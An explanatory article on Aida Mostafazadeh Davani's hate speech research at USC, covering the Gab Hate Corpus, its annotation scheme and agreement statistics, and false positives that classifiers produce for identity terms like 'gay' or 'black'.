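# Aida Mostafazadeh Davani's hate speech research at USC: the Gab Hate Corpus and false positives from identity terms

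## The two papers, their authors and the problem they addressed

Aida Mostafazadeh Davani is a computer scientist who studies how people's judgements and biases enter language software through its training data. As a doctoral student at the University of Southern California (USC), she coauthored two linked works on hate speech. One is the Gab Hate Corpus (GHC), a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. At least three trained annotators labelled each post for "hate-based rhetoric", the corpus's term for the language it covers. The other is a paper for the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. It addresses a problem with classifiers trained on such labelled posts, which mistakenly learn to treat words that merely name a group, such as "Muslim" or "gay", as signs of hate.

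The corpus provides examples for training a classifier, and the ACL paper aims to correct an error that results from training on them.

### Authorship and dates

The corpus first appeared as a preprint on PsyArXiv, an archive for psychology papers. The preprint's date is uncertain. A library catalogue record gives 2018, but the ACL paper, *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), by Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, cites it as a 2020 work under a different title. The ACL paper has five authors and was presented in July 2020 as a short paper in the conference's ethics track. The journal version of the preprint, *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (2022), by Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, has 22 authors and appears on pages 79 to 108 of volume 56 of *Language Resources and Evaluation*. The ACL paper puts the size of the corpus at 27,655 posts, ten fewer than the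 preprint and the journal article do.

Brendan Kennedy is first author of both papers, and Davani is third. A note on the ACL paper lists Kennedy and Xisen Jin as equal contributors. Neither that paper nor the journal's page for the corpus article otherwise records who did what, so there is no basis for crediting any part of either work to Davani alone.

The papers came from two USC research groups. Davani belonged to the Computational Social Science lab and worked with Morteza Dehghani, who holds posts in psychology and computer science and is the corresponding author of the corpus article. A National Science Foundation grant to Dehghani funded the corpus and part of the ACL paper; USC Dornsife's page on Dehghani lists the project as one on computational methods to predict hate crimes. Xiang Ren, then an assistant professor of computer science, leads the INK lab, which specialises in language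 processing. Davani's web page describes the ACL paper as a collaboration with that lab. The paper's correction depends on a technique that Jin and Ren had recently developed with other colleagues for explaining a model's predictions.

Davani came to USC in 2017 after earning two degrees in software engineering at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, according to her CV. Interviewed for the Daily Trojan article *USC student Aida Davani tackles hate speech through AI*, she said she preferred "asking new questions" to improving a model's performance on an established one. Her mentor, Dehghani, described her in the article as building a bridge between computer science and psychological theories of prejudice. Her later first-author studies, including *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), by Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, examine the annotators themselves and what a dataset loses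 when researchers discard annotators' disagreements. Her dissertation, "Integrating Annotator Biases into Modeling Subjective Language Classification Tasks", which she defended in April 2022, was on the same subject.

She spent part of 2021 with Google's Ethical AI team and joined Google Research in August 2022 as a research scientist on its Responsible AI team. According to her CV, her group there is Technology, AI, Society and Culture. Her Google Research profile page lists publications as recent as 2025 but no job title.

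### How researchers train and score a hate speech classifier

A hate speech classifier is a program that labels a post as hate or not hate. To build one, researchers collect posts and ask several annotators to judge each post against a written definition. The annotators do not always agree. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) report in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* that researchers commonly combine the separate judgements into a single "ground truth" label, for instance by majority vote. To train the model, researchers compare its prediction for each post with the label and adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. They then test it on labelled posts held back from training.

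For the ACL paper, Kennedy and colleagues trained their models on 24,353 posts from the corpus, of which 2,027 (about 8%) were labeled "hate", and tested them on 1,586, of which 372 (about 23%) were. They stratified the test set by the kind of group a post targets rather than drawing it purely at random.

Kennedy and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier. The simpler one is logistic regression on a "bag of words", which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. The other is BERT, a 2018 language model already trained on a large amount of general text, whose representation of a word depends on the words around it. They added a final layer that produces one score for "hate" and one for "non-hate", then fine-tuned the model by training it further on the labelled posts.

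Simple accuracy is a poor measure of such a classifier. Suppose that 100 posts include 10 that are hateful. A program that never flags anything is right 90 times out of 100 and is useless. Now suppose that a real classifier flags 12 posts, of which 8 are hateful and 4 are not:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Post is hate | 8 | 2 |
| Post is not hate | 4 (false positives) | 86 |

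A false positive is a post that is not hate speech but that the classifier labels as hate, and there are four here. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hate, 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The two usually pull against each other, because a classifier that flags more freely catches more hate and also more innocent posts. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

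F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 73%. A program that flags nothing has high accuracy but a recall of zero, so its F1 is also zero.

The same imbalance affects training. Because 8% of the posts are hateful, a model could reach 92% accuracy on the training set by labeling every post "not hate". Kennedy and colleagues countered this by giving each hateful post ten times the weight of a non-hateful one when calculating the model's error. This is a standard remedy, but it also makes a model more likely to flag borderline posts.

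### Why researchers turned to Gab

Hate speech is rare in ordinary samples of online text. A researcher who drew posts at random from a large, moderated network would pay annotators to read many harmless messages for each hateful one, and the resulting set might still hold too few hateful examples to train a model on. Kennedy and colleagues note that researchers can instead search for posts containing chosen keywords or sample from places with unusually high rates of hate speech. Keyword searches miss hate speech that does not use the listed words.

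Gab opened in August 2016 as an alternative to Twitter and welcomed users whom other networks had banned or suspended. In *What is Gab?*, Zannettou, Bradlyn and colleagues (2018) analysed 22 million posts by 336,000 users from the site's first year and a half. They found that it attracted alt-right users, conspiracy theorists and trolls, but that people used it mainly to share and discuss news and world events. Gab had minimal rules on content, and researchers could obtain its posts in bulk. *Shouting into the Void* describes a database of 37 million posts, running to December 2018. Gab became widely known in October 2018, when reporters found that the suspect in the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting had posted there.

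The posts in the corpus come from a 2018 archive published by Pushshift, a service that collects social media data, so they reflect Gab in its early years, when it was smaller. The Intercept's *Inside Gab, the Online Safe Space for Far-Right Extremists* later reported on data that a hacker copied in February 2021, which covered more than 4 million accounts. About 2.4 million of these were created in the six weeks after the attack on the US Capitol that January, and only about 100,000 accounts appeared to be in regular use.

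The corpus is a random sample of that archive, with no keyword filter. About one in twelve training posts was labeled as hate. That is probably a far higher share than a mainstream network would yield, but it still gives a model only about 2,000 hateful posts to learn from.

### How a neutral word comes to signal hate

Sampling from a site like Gab eases the shortage of hateful examples but skews how the names of targeted groups appear in the data. When hostile users write much of a site's content about Muslims, Jews or gay people, the names of those groups appear disproportionately in hateful posts. Neutral uses, such as a news report about a mosque or someone mentioning a partner, are scarce. A group's name then predicts the label fairly well in the training data, and a model that relies on it will score well on that data.

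*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018) is the standard early account of this problem. Dixon, Li and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, on a classifier for "toxic" comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to make people leave a discussion. They trained it on 127,820 comments from pages where Wikipedia editors talk to one another. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

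The authors traced the fault to word frequencies. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their held-out test set were toxic, so a comment containing the word had about a 58% chance of being toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reports a similar figure from a direct count of the released data, where 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" were toxic. The same calculation for other terms shows how much the problem varies by word. The last column is approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

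| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |

A model trained on these comments will be right more often if it guesses "toxic" whenever "gay" appears and nothing else in the comment points clearly either way. A more capable model could in principle use the surrounding words to tell the insult from the plain statement. But Dixon and colleagues point out that with too few harmless examples of the term, the model makes hardly any errors that would make it learn the difference.

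They called this identity term bias, which they said a model has when it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. They distinguished it from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, the bias makes it harder to discuss anything involving the word "gay". If moderators instead read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones straight away, harmless comments containing the word may appear sooner than others.

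To correct the imbalance, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic, until the terms with the worst imbalance were no more common in toxic text than in the data as a whole. To test the result, they generated 77,000 short sentences from templates, half of them toxic, placing different identity terms in the same slot. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on the template sentences and barely changed on ordinary comments, from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of randomly chosen comments did not help, so the gain came from the balancing rather than the extra text. The gain was small, however, and the template sentences were much simpler than real comments.

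*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared an early version of a toxicity model with a later one built with these techniques, and found that the bias was reduced but still present. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) examined machine-written text that Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, had rated as toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the flagged passages and 0.7% of all passages. As a rough check, one author read 50 passages and judged about a third to be false positives, a third toxic and the rest unclear.

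Errors of this kind affect people who write about the groups in question, often as members of them. In *Context Reduces Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection Algorithms*, USC's own account of the ACL paper, Dawson (2020) discusses the work alongside an earlier finding that models were 1.5 times more likely to flag tweets by African Americans as offensive. That finding concerns who wrote the tweet, whereas the ACL paper concerns which words a text contains, so a classifier could improve on one problem without improving on the other.

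Kennedy and colleagues found the same weakness in classifiers trained on the Gab Hate Corpus. They changed the training procedure, whereas Dixon and colleagues had changed the data. They illustrated the error with two texts containing the word "black": a New York Times sentence reporting that for many Africans "the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black", and a Gab post asserting that black people will always be the most backward race in the world. Their fine-tuned BERT model labelled both as hate speech.

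## What the Gab Hate Corpus counts as hate speech

Whether a flagged post is a false positive depends on the definition its annotators applied when labeling it. The Gab Hate Corpus defines hate-based rhetoric as "language that intends to attack the dignity of a group of people". The attack may consist of inciting violence, encouraging such incitement, or inciting hatred. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) gave this short definition to members of the public in a later experiment, reported in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*. The corpus's annotators worked from a fuller manual. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) restate the manual's definitions and example posts in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*.

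Most rudeness falls outside the definition. Insulting one person, however crudely, attacks a group's dignity only if it targets that person as a member of the group. Annotators were to count a slur if the writer used it "in a manner intended to wound", and to ignore casual uses, such as the altered spelling of the N-word that often marks colloquial speech.

The definition also excludes criticism of a group's ideas, because it concerns people rather than beliefs. A post arguing that a religious doctrine is false, or that communism has failed wherever governments have tried it, doesn't attack anyone's dignity. This distinction is hard to apply because the scheme includes ideology and political affiliation among the grounds on which a post can target people. When a writer calls communism a disease, the annotator has to decide whether the writer means the doctrine or its followers.

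Later users of the corpus do not always repeat its definition exactly. *Perspectives in Play* (2025), which uses the corpus as one of its datasets, describes hate speech as language that dehumanises or derogates, attacks human dignity, incites violence or supports a hateful ideology such as white supremacy. The manual also counts support for white supremacy, but its treatment of slurs depends on intent, which this wording leaves out.

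### Where the definition comes from

In the corpus article, Kennedy and colleagues describe the scheme as a synthesis of legal precedent, earlier coding schemes, and definitions from psychology and sociology. American law was of little use as a model. *The (moral) language of hate* (Kennedy, Golazizian and colleagues, 2023) notes that most Western democracies have legislated against hate speech, while the First Amendment protects it in the United States. The ACL paper therefore traces the concept to criminal codes outside the country, and the corpus article cites Germany's.

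The legal terms have fairly settled meanings. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), a separate attempt to turn European Union law into instructions for annotators, takes its definitions from German case law. Inciting means influencing other people's emotions and intellect, with a clear intent to do so. Inciting hatred means creating a hostile attitude, and inciting violence means making others resolve to commit violence, which can include forced expulsion and pogroms.

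Like the EU's Framework Decision, the corpus's definition pairs hatred with violence and emphasizes intent, but it covers a much wider range of groups. The Framework Decision limits hatred to grounds of race, colour, religion, descent, and national or ethnic origin, so an attack on women or liberals could count as hate speech in the corpus without meeting the EU definition.

The other sources shaped particular labels. The test for a call for violence comes from Susan Benesch's 2012 work on "dangerous speech", meaning speech that raises the risk of group violence. The distinction between explicit and implicit hate comes from a 2017 typology of abusive language by Zeerak Waseem and colleagues. The dignity label draws on Nick Haslam's 2006 review of research on dehumanisation, the denial that other people are fully human.

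### The labels in order

An annotator first considers whether a post is an assault on human dignity ("human degradation" in the ACL paper). In the plainest cases, the writer asserts that a group is inferior in intelligence, genetics or some other human quality, compares it with something subhuman, or uses a slur to cause harm. The label also covers posts that incite hatred through a stereotype or a historical or political reference, if the annotator can confidently assess the writer's intent. Posts that support white supremacy, make negative claims about a group's rights or reduce its power also qualify. Examples include telling immigrants to go back to their own countries, and a post whose writer says that black people sold other black people into slavery and that white people "just happened to buy them", then denies being racist.

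A call for violence is any endorsement of aggression against people because of the group they belong to. Aggression includes genocide, exclusion and segregation as well as physical attack. In one of the manual's examples, the writer makes a veiled threat that black Americans will regret the days when they "were allowed to live free". In another post, the writer calls the Republican politician Paul Ryan a traitor and regrets that the country no longer hangs traitors. That post is more openly violent, but it does not qualify because its target is one man and not a group.

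Annotators judge an assault on dignity by the writer's intent, and a call for violence by how the audience most likely to react would have understood the words at the time. The two labels overlap because segregation is listed as a form of aggression under call for violence, and advocating a segregated society is also an example of an assault on dignity.

The annotator then marks the kind of group under attack. The table below lists the manual's eight categories, and its last column shows the eight groups that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues list as the most frequently targeted in the corpus.

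| Kind of group | Examples in the manual | Frequent targets |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Hostility to Asian, Latino, black, Arab or Jewish people | African Americans, Jews |
| Nationality or region | General xenophobia, hostility to a country or region | Immigrants |
| Gender | Hostility to women, men or trans people | Women |
| Religion or spiritual belief | Hostility to Muslims or Christians | Muslims |
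| Sexual orientation | None | Gay people |
| Ideology | Conservative, liberal, leftist, right-wing | Communists |
| Political identification | Membership of a political organisation, such as a party | Liberals |
| Mental or physical health | Physical disability | None |

Some of the boundaries are loose. The manual lists "liberal" as an example of an ideology, yet Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues chose liberals to represent political affiliation.

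The framing label separates explicit hate, which is unambiguous in its potential to be hateful, from implicit hate, which does not immediately suggest hatred. Implicit hate typically relies on sarcasm, irony or metaphor rather than openly hateful terms. In the manual's example of implicit hate, the writer argues that being born in America does not make someone American, just as being born in Japan does not make a white man Japanese, and leaves the reader to conclude that nationality follows race.

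Vulgar and offensive language, which covers derogatory language and personal attacks, is a separate category and does not by itself make a post hateful. One example of vulgarity without hate is a crude complaint about women who want babies. But an obscene post about women at the BBC counts as an assault on dignity, because its writer uses the obscenities to degrade them as women and mocks their intelligence. Both posts contain the same gendered insult, so an annotator has to judge each one by the rest of its text.

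### The posts and the people who labelled them

Kennedy and colleagues drew the posts at random from Pushshift's archive of Gab, so the annotators saw sarcastic, coded and merely vulgar posts about as often as Gab's users wrote them. The researchers call the sample representative in the corpus article's abstract. It represents Gab in its early years, but not social media in general.

Eighteen research assistants labelled the posts after in-person training on the manual. They produced 91,967 annotations, or about 3.3 per post. The mean was 5,109 posts per annotator and the median was 4,044, so some labelled considerably more than others, and their reading of the manual influenced the corpus more.

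Reading thousands of such posts can be harmful. The corpus article cites research on how organisations can prevent vicarious trauma, the distress people develop from exposure to others' suffering, and on mindfulness training for first responders. It also cites news reports of content moderators who said their work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder.

In the experiment by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, 1,228 American adults received only the short definition, and 371 of them (30%) failed the initial checks. Participants had to confirm that they understood the definition and then correctly label three test items, two openly hateful and one merely informative. Inattention probably explains some of these failures, as it does in many online surveys.

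### Three hard posts

The ACL paper quotes a post from the corpus that says Donald Trump was criticized for calling Haiti, El Salvador and Africa "shitholes", and adds that he was simply speaking the truth. Kennedy and colleagues use it as an example of a post that requires background information and reasoning across sentences. The post insults places, and contains no threat or slur against a people. To see an assault on dignity, a reader has to connect the "truth" in the second sentence with the insult in the first, and take contempt for a country as contempt for the people who come from it. The manual allows this reading, since it includes nationality and region among the possible targets of hate and counts implicit hate. But an annotator could also read the post as a blunt opinion about living conditions, and the manual requires annotators to be confident about intent.

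In a different kind of difficult case, a writer recalls growing up in the 1950s using several ethnic slurs and joking about every race, including the writer's own, and blames the left for spoiling the fun. Under the manual, this is an assault on dignity because the post includes an inherently degrading word and the use is not colloquial. The writer reports the slurs as memories and professes no ill will, so the post would seem not to qualify under the rule about an intention to wound, but the presence of the word decides the case.

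In the third post, the writer says that if every Jew left Europe, "white traitor" parties that approve of mass immigration would remain, and that these parties are the head to cut off. Taken literally, the post shifts blame away from Jews, but the manual gives it as an example of promoting antisemitism, presumably because the writer assumes that Jews are part of the problem. The line about cutting off the head could also be a call for violence against people for their politics, or just a figure of speech for defeating a government. An annotator needs to know the conspiracy theory to recognize the antisemitism, and has to guess at the audience to decide whether the line calls for violence.

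### What one yes-or-no label leaves out

For the ACL paper, Kennedy and colleagues reduced the scheme to a single label. A post is "hate" if it carries either of the main labels, assault on human dignity or call for violence, and "non-hate" otherwise. By this rule, their training and test sets together contain 2,399 hateful posts, but they do not report how many carry each of the main labels.

Merging the two labels helps because there are few positive examples, and splitting them would leave a model even fewer of each kind of hate to learn from. It also makes the overlap between the labels harmless, since a post that advocates segregation counts as hate whichever label an annotator picks.

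The drawback is that the threat to black Americans, the reminiscence about slurs and the remark about the slave trade all get the same label. A model trained on that label gets no information about which group a writer attacked, by what means, or how openly. The non-hate class is just as mixed, with obscene personal abuse alongside neutral posts about the news. A single F1 score also hides these differences, since a model could miss most calls for violence and still have a respectable score if it caught enough assaults on dignity.

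### How later researchers have judged the scheme

Even the unmerged labels are coarse for some purposes. The corpus's framing label marks a post as implicit but doesn't record how it conveys hate, so a veiled threat and a sarcastic stereotype can get the same label. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues argue in *Latent Hatred* (2021) that most research had focused on overt hate speech and neglected the more pervasive kind that relies on coded or indirect language, so they introduced a taxonomy of implicit hate speech and a benchmark corpus.

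Agarwal and colleagues had an expert on hateful content compare the corpus's scheme with two alternatives that a language model had drafted for the same concept. The expert gave the corpus's scheme 1 out of 5 for clarity, for how well it connects the concept to observable text, and for how finely it separates cases. The drafts also scored 1 for clarity, but 2 and 3 on the other two measures. One complaint was that the corpus's definition of explicit rhetoric is too broad. The definition does little more than restate the word. The corpus's scheme did better on its grounding in theory and its coverage, scoring 4 out of 5 for each.

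These scores are weak evidence against the corpus because they come from one person, a coauthor, and apply to a version that Agarwal and colleagues had converted from prose into their own format. In a second test, which did not depend on the expert's opinion, they labelled the same texts under the corpus's scheme and under the more elaborate of the two drafts, then measured how well one set of labels predicted the other. Knowing either set removed only a little over a third of the uncertainty about the other, so two reasonable accounts of hate-based rhetoric can lead to quite different labels for the same texts.

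The choice of definition also affects whether an individual post counts as hate speech. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions from laws, dictionaries, Wikipedia, research papers and platform policies. One of their examples, a sentence that applies an anti-gay slur to collectivists, is hate speech under a definition that covers sexual orientation and political opinion, but not under one that omits both. The Gab Hate Corpus's definition covers both, so a classifier trained on it may flag posts that another dataset's annotators would not have labeled as hate speech. Korre and colleagues also found that changing the definition in the prompt changed the answers of three openly available language models.

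A more precise definition would not remove every difficulty. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of how researchers categorise hate speech, applies the sociologist Max Weber's types of social action to it. Some hate speech serves a political goal, some vents an emotion, and some expresses the speaker's beliefs about race, gender or religion. Judgements about the last kind depend heavily on whether the observer shares those beliefs, and the survey treats both annotators and annotation guidelines as observers. An annotator who agrees with the post about Haiti may read it as a statement of fact, while a colleague with the same training reads it as contempt.

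## How far the annotators agreed, and what lay behind their disagreement

The annotators of the Gab Hate Corpus often disagreed about which posts were hateful. In their 2021 preprint on stereotypes, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.23 for the hate label, which is low, and a prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) of 0.67. They consider PABAK more appropriate because the corpus has so few hateful posts.

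The number of judgements is unclear. The preprint gives 91,967, but *Dealing with Disagreements*, by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, gives 86,529 for the same 18 annotators and 27,665 posts. Neither paper explains the difference of 5,438, or about 6%. The averages in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, by Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024), match the smaller count, so the released data may contain 86,529 judgements.

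### How kappa and PABAK work

Both statistics start from observed agreement, P_o. This is the share of a post's annotator pairs who chose the same label, averaged over all posts. For a post with three annotators, the share is 1 if they all agree and 1/3 if they split two to one, because only one of the three pairs agrees.

Some of that agreement would occur even if annotators labelled posts at random. If p is the share of all labels that are "hate", two labels drawn at random match with probability

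P_e = p² + (1 − p)²

Fleiss's kappa is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

It is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. PABAK, which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993, sets chance agreement at 0.5 whatever the real proportions are:

PABAK = (P_o − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2P_o − 1

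The published PABAK of 0.67 implies that pairs of annotators agreed 83.5% of the time. For the published kappa to be 0.23, chance agreement must have been about 78.6%, the level expected when roughly 12% of labels are "hate".

A separate figure supports this reconstruction. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators were unanimous on 75.38% of the corpus's posts. If the rest all split two to one, pairs of annotators would have agreed 83.6% of the time.

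The table compares the reconstructed corpus with random labelling at the same rate, for every 1,000 pairs of judgements.

| | Reconstructed corpus | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both "hate" | 40 | 15 |
| One "hate", one "not hate" | 165 | 214 |
| Both "not hate" | 795 | 771 |
| Observed agreement | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| PABAK | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.23 | 0 |

PABAK makes a hard task look reliable here. Annotators who labelled posts at random, choosing "hate" 12% of the time, would still score 0.57. Nearly all the agreement was on posts that both annotators labelled "not hate". A second annotator agreed with a "not hate" label about 91% of the time but with a "hate" label only about a third of the time, so a classifier has to learn what hate looks like from the labels on which annotators agreed least.

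Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is, so it can be low even when annotators agree on most posts, and a low value does not by itself show that they were careless. Belay and colleagues list a Hausa dataset in which annotators were unanimous on 76.10% of posts, almost the same share as in the Gab corpus. Its Cohen's kappa (a version of the statistic for pairs of annotators) is 0.65, compared with 0.28 for the Gab corpus. The Hausa labels are more evenly spread, with 31% abusive and 68% neutral, so annotators would agree less often by chance.

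*MISO-BR* (2026), which presents a Brazilian Portuguese corpus on misogyny, warns against comparing kappas across differently sampled corpora for this reason. Its creators deliberately included many misogynistic texts, which brought chance agreement down to 50.3%. Their annotators agreed 89.5% of the time, six percentage points more than the Gab annotators, and their kappa was 0.79. If chance agreement had been as high as in the Gab corpus, the same 89.5% would have given a kappa of about 0.51. The balance of labels therefore accounts for about half the gap between the two kappas, and better agreement accounts for the rest.

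Low agreement scores are common in this field. Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, cite kappas of 0.17 for a hate speech dataset, 0.15 for a dataset of hateful memes, and 0.54 for hate in a third dataset. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports 0.50 for a three-way choice between hateful, offensive and neutral posts.

### Whether the disagreement is noise

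Majority voting works well when disagreement is mostly random error, since the other two annotators outvote one annotator's mistake. It works less well if annotators differ consistently, because the vote then keeps discarding the same people's views. *Dealing with Disagreements* points out that majority voting can also produce contradictory labels, where a phrase counts as hateful in one post and harmless in another simply because different annotators read them.

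Some disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. Vidgen and colleagues cite an earlier study of prejudice against East Asia in which annotation mistakes caused 27% of a classifier's errors. For their own dataset of about 25,000 Reddit entries, two annotators labelled each entry separately, then discussed every disagreement with an expert until they agreed. This process corrects oversights but still produces a single label.

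The Gab corpus was designed to produce consistent answers, and Sarumi and colleagues class its guidelines as "prescriptive", meaning that they discourage annotators from relying on personal opinion. Yet its annotators agreed less than those of any of the other six datasets in the comparison, scoring 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

Evidence suggests that this disagreement was not purely random. For *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict from a post's text how much its annotators would disagree. Its predictions correlated at 0.47 with the actual disagreement, which would be impossible if annotators made mistakes equally often on every kind of post. But ambiguous wording could explain that result even if the annotators' beliefs did not differ.

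### Stereotypes among members of the public

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), the published version of the 2021 preprint, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues looked for the influence of beliefs about the groups that posts mention. They used the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology in which people judge groups mainly on warmth (whether the group means well) and competence (whether it is capable).

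In Study 1, 857 American adults, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, rated a typical member of each of eight groups on eight-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings for friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness to measure warmth, and used the intelligence rating alone to measure competence. Participants then labelled 56 posts, seven about each group, chosen from those on which the corpus's own annotators had disagreed most.

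A one-point rise in a group's perceived competence was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts about that group and 25.2% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. Warmth had no significant association with either. The researchers suggest that people are more alert to attacks on groups they regard as competent and tend to overlook attacks on other groups.

The effect on hate labels is small. The seven points between the bottom and top of the scale would correspond to about 23% more hate labels. When the researchers included the participants who had failed the attention and comprehension checks, the associations weakened to about 2% more hate labels and 16% lower odds of disagreement.

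The published formula for a participant's disagreement also appears to be wrong, because it counts the people who gave the same label and so measures agreement. The authors interpret the result as disagreement throughout, so the mistake is probably in the formula, not the analysis. If the analysis did follow the formula, the finding on disagreement would be reversed.

The association also doesn't show that stereotypes changed the labels. Political loyalty might lead a Democrat both to rate liberals as more intelligent and to notice attacks on them more quickly. To test whether stereotypes affect labels, an experiment would have to change people's view of a group and then see whether their labels changed.

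### Stereotypes in the corpus and its classifiers

The corpus's annotators never rated the groups, so in Study 2 the researchers measured stereotypes with word embeddings. These are lists of numbers that represent each word according to which other words appear near it, in this case in English Wikipedia. A group's competence score is the average similarity between its name and 192 words associated with competence, and its warmth score is the same average for 184 words associated with warmth.

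The researchers applied these scores to the 5,535 posts that mention at least one of the groups. Annotators disagreed less about posts that mention groups with higher competence or warmth scores. The published coefficients imply that the odds of disagreement are about 19% lower for each standard deviation increase in competence and about 8% lower for the same increase in warmth. These results held when the researchers accounted for how often each group appears.

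In Study 1, members of the public gave more hate labels to posts about groups they considered competent, but the corpus's majority vote was less likely to be "hate" when a post mentioned a group with a high competence score. The researchers offer two explanations. One is that the corpus's annotators were undergraduate research assistants, mostly young and liberal, who had trained on the manual and passed a test of about thirty messages. The other is that Gab's users may have attacked the lower-scoring groups more often, whereas Study 1 used the same number of posts for each group.

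The second explanation could also account for some of the disagreement. If Gab's users rarely attack a group, most posts about it are plainly harmless and annotators will agree on them. Groups that attract more hostility also attract more borderline posts, so annotators could disagree more about those groups without stereotyping them.

The embedding scores are also a poor substitute for what people believe. Across the eight groups in Study 1, they correlated with participants' ratings at −0.07 for competence and 0.09 for warmth, which is almost no relationship. Participants rated Jewish people as the most competent of the eight groups, but the embeddings put them below the average. Eight groups are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers describe the embedding scores as "normative" stereotypes, present in a culture's language, rather than any individual's opinion. Even so, Study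 2 does not confirm that the beliefs measured in Study 1 influenced the corpus's annotators.

Study 3 tested whether the same scores predict a classifier's mistakes. The researchers used BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same type) and a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler method based on word counts. They trained each model on a random 80% of the corpus and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times. The table gives the change in errors for a one-point rise in a group's competence score. The points are probably on a rescaled measure, since the original scores run only from −0.03 to 0.22.

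| Model | Average F1 | Change in false positives | Change in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 48.2% | −20% | −10% |
| RoBERTa | 47.7% | −14% | +5% |
| SVM | 35.4% | −9% | −9% |

All three models wrongly flagged fewer posts about groups with higher competence scores, and the pattern for warmth was similar but weaker. The results for missed hate speech were inconsistent. BERT's false positive ratio for individual terms ranged from 0.03 for "Buddhist" to 1.00 for several terms, including "bisexual".

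Some of these ratios are based on very little text. "Non-binary" appears in only 13 of the 553,300 test predictions. Since each post was in the test set about 20 times over the 100 rounds, those 13 predictions probably come from a single post. Because of this repetition, the study also has far fewer independent errors than predictions, so its very small p-values may make the results look more certain than they are.

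The link to annotators is also indirect, because Gab's skewed mix of posts can produce false positives even when every label is correct. Study 3 shows that false positives affect some groups more than others, but it does not separate the effect of the annotators' judgements from that of Gab's users. The researchers note that they studied one English-language corpus and participants from one country.

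### Predicting each annotator separately

If annotators differ consistently, a model can learn each annotator's judgements separately and then combine them. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran tested this on the corpus. Their multi-task model uses one BERT model to represent a post and adds 18 small output layers, one per annotator. During training, each layer learns only from the posts its annotator labelled, while the shared BERT model learns from all the posts. To classify a new post, the model predicts all 18 judgements and takes a majority vote.

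They compared it with an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels, an ensemble of 18 separately trained models, and a multi-label model that predicts all 18 judgements from a single output layer. The table shows how well each one predicted the annotators' majority vote, averaged over five rounds of cross-validation, in which every post is used for testing once.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
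|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.53 | 68.78 | 57.32 |
| Ensemble | 63.98 | 46.09 | 53.54 |
| Multi-label | 66.02 | 50.16 | 56.94 |
| Multi-task | 59.03 | 59.98 | 59.49 |

The multi-task model gained about two points of F1, but the kind of error it made changed more, with precision rising by more than nine points and recall falling by almost nine. Some of this change may come from flagging fewer posts, which researchers could also achieve with an ordinary classifier by raising the score needed to flag a post.

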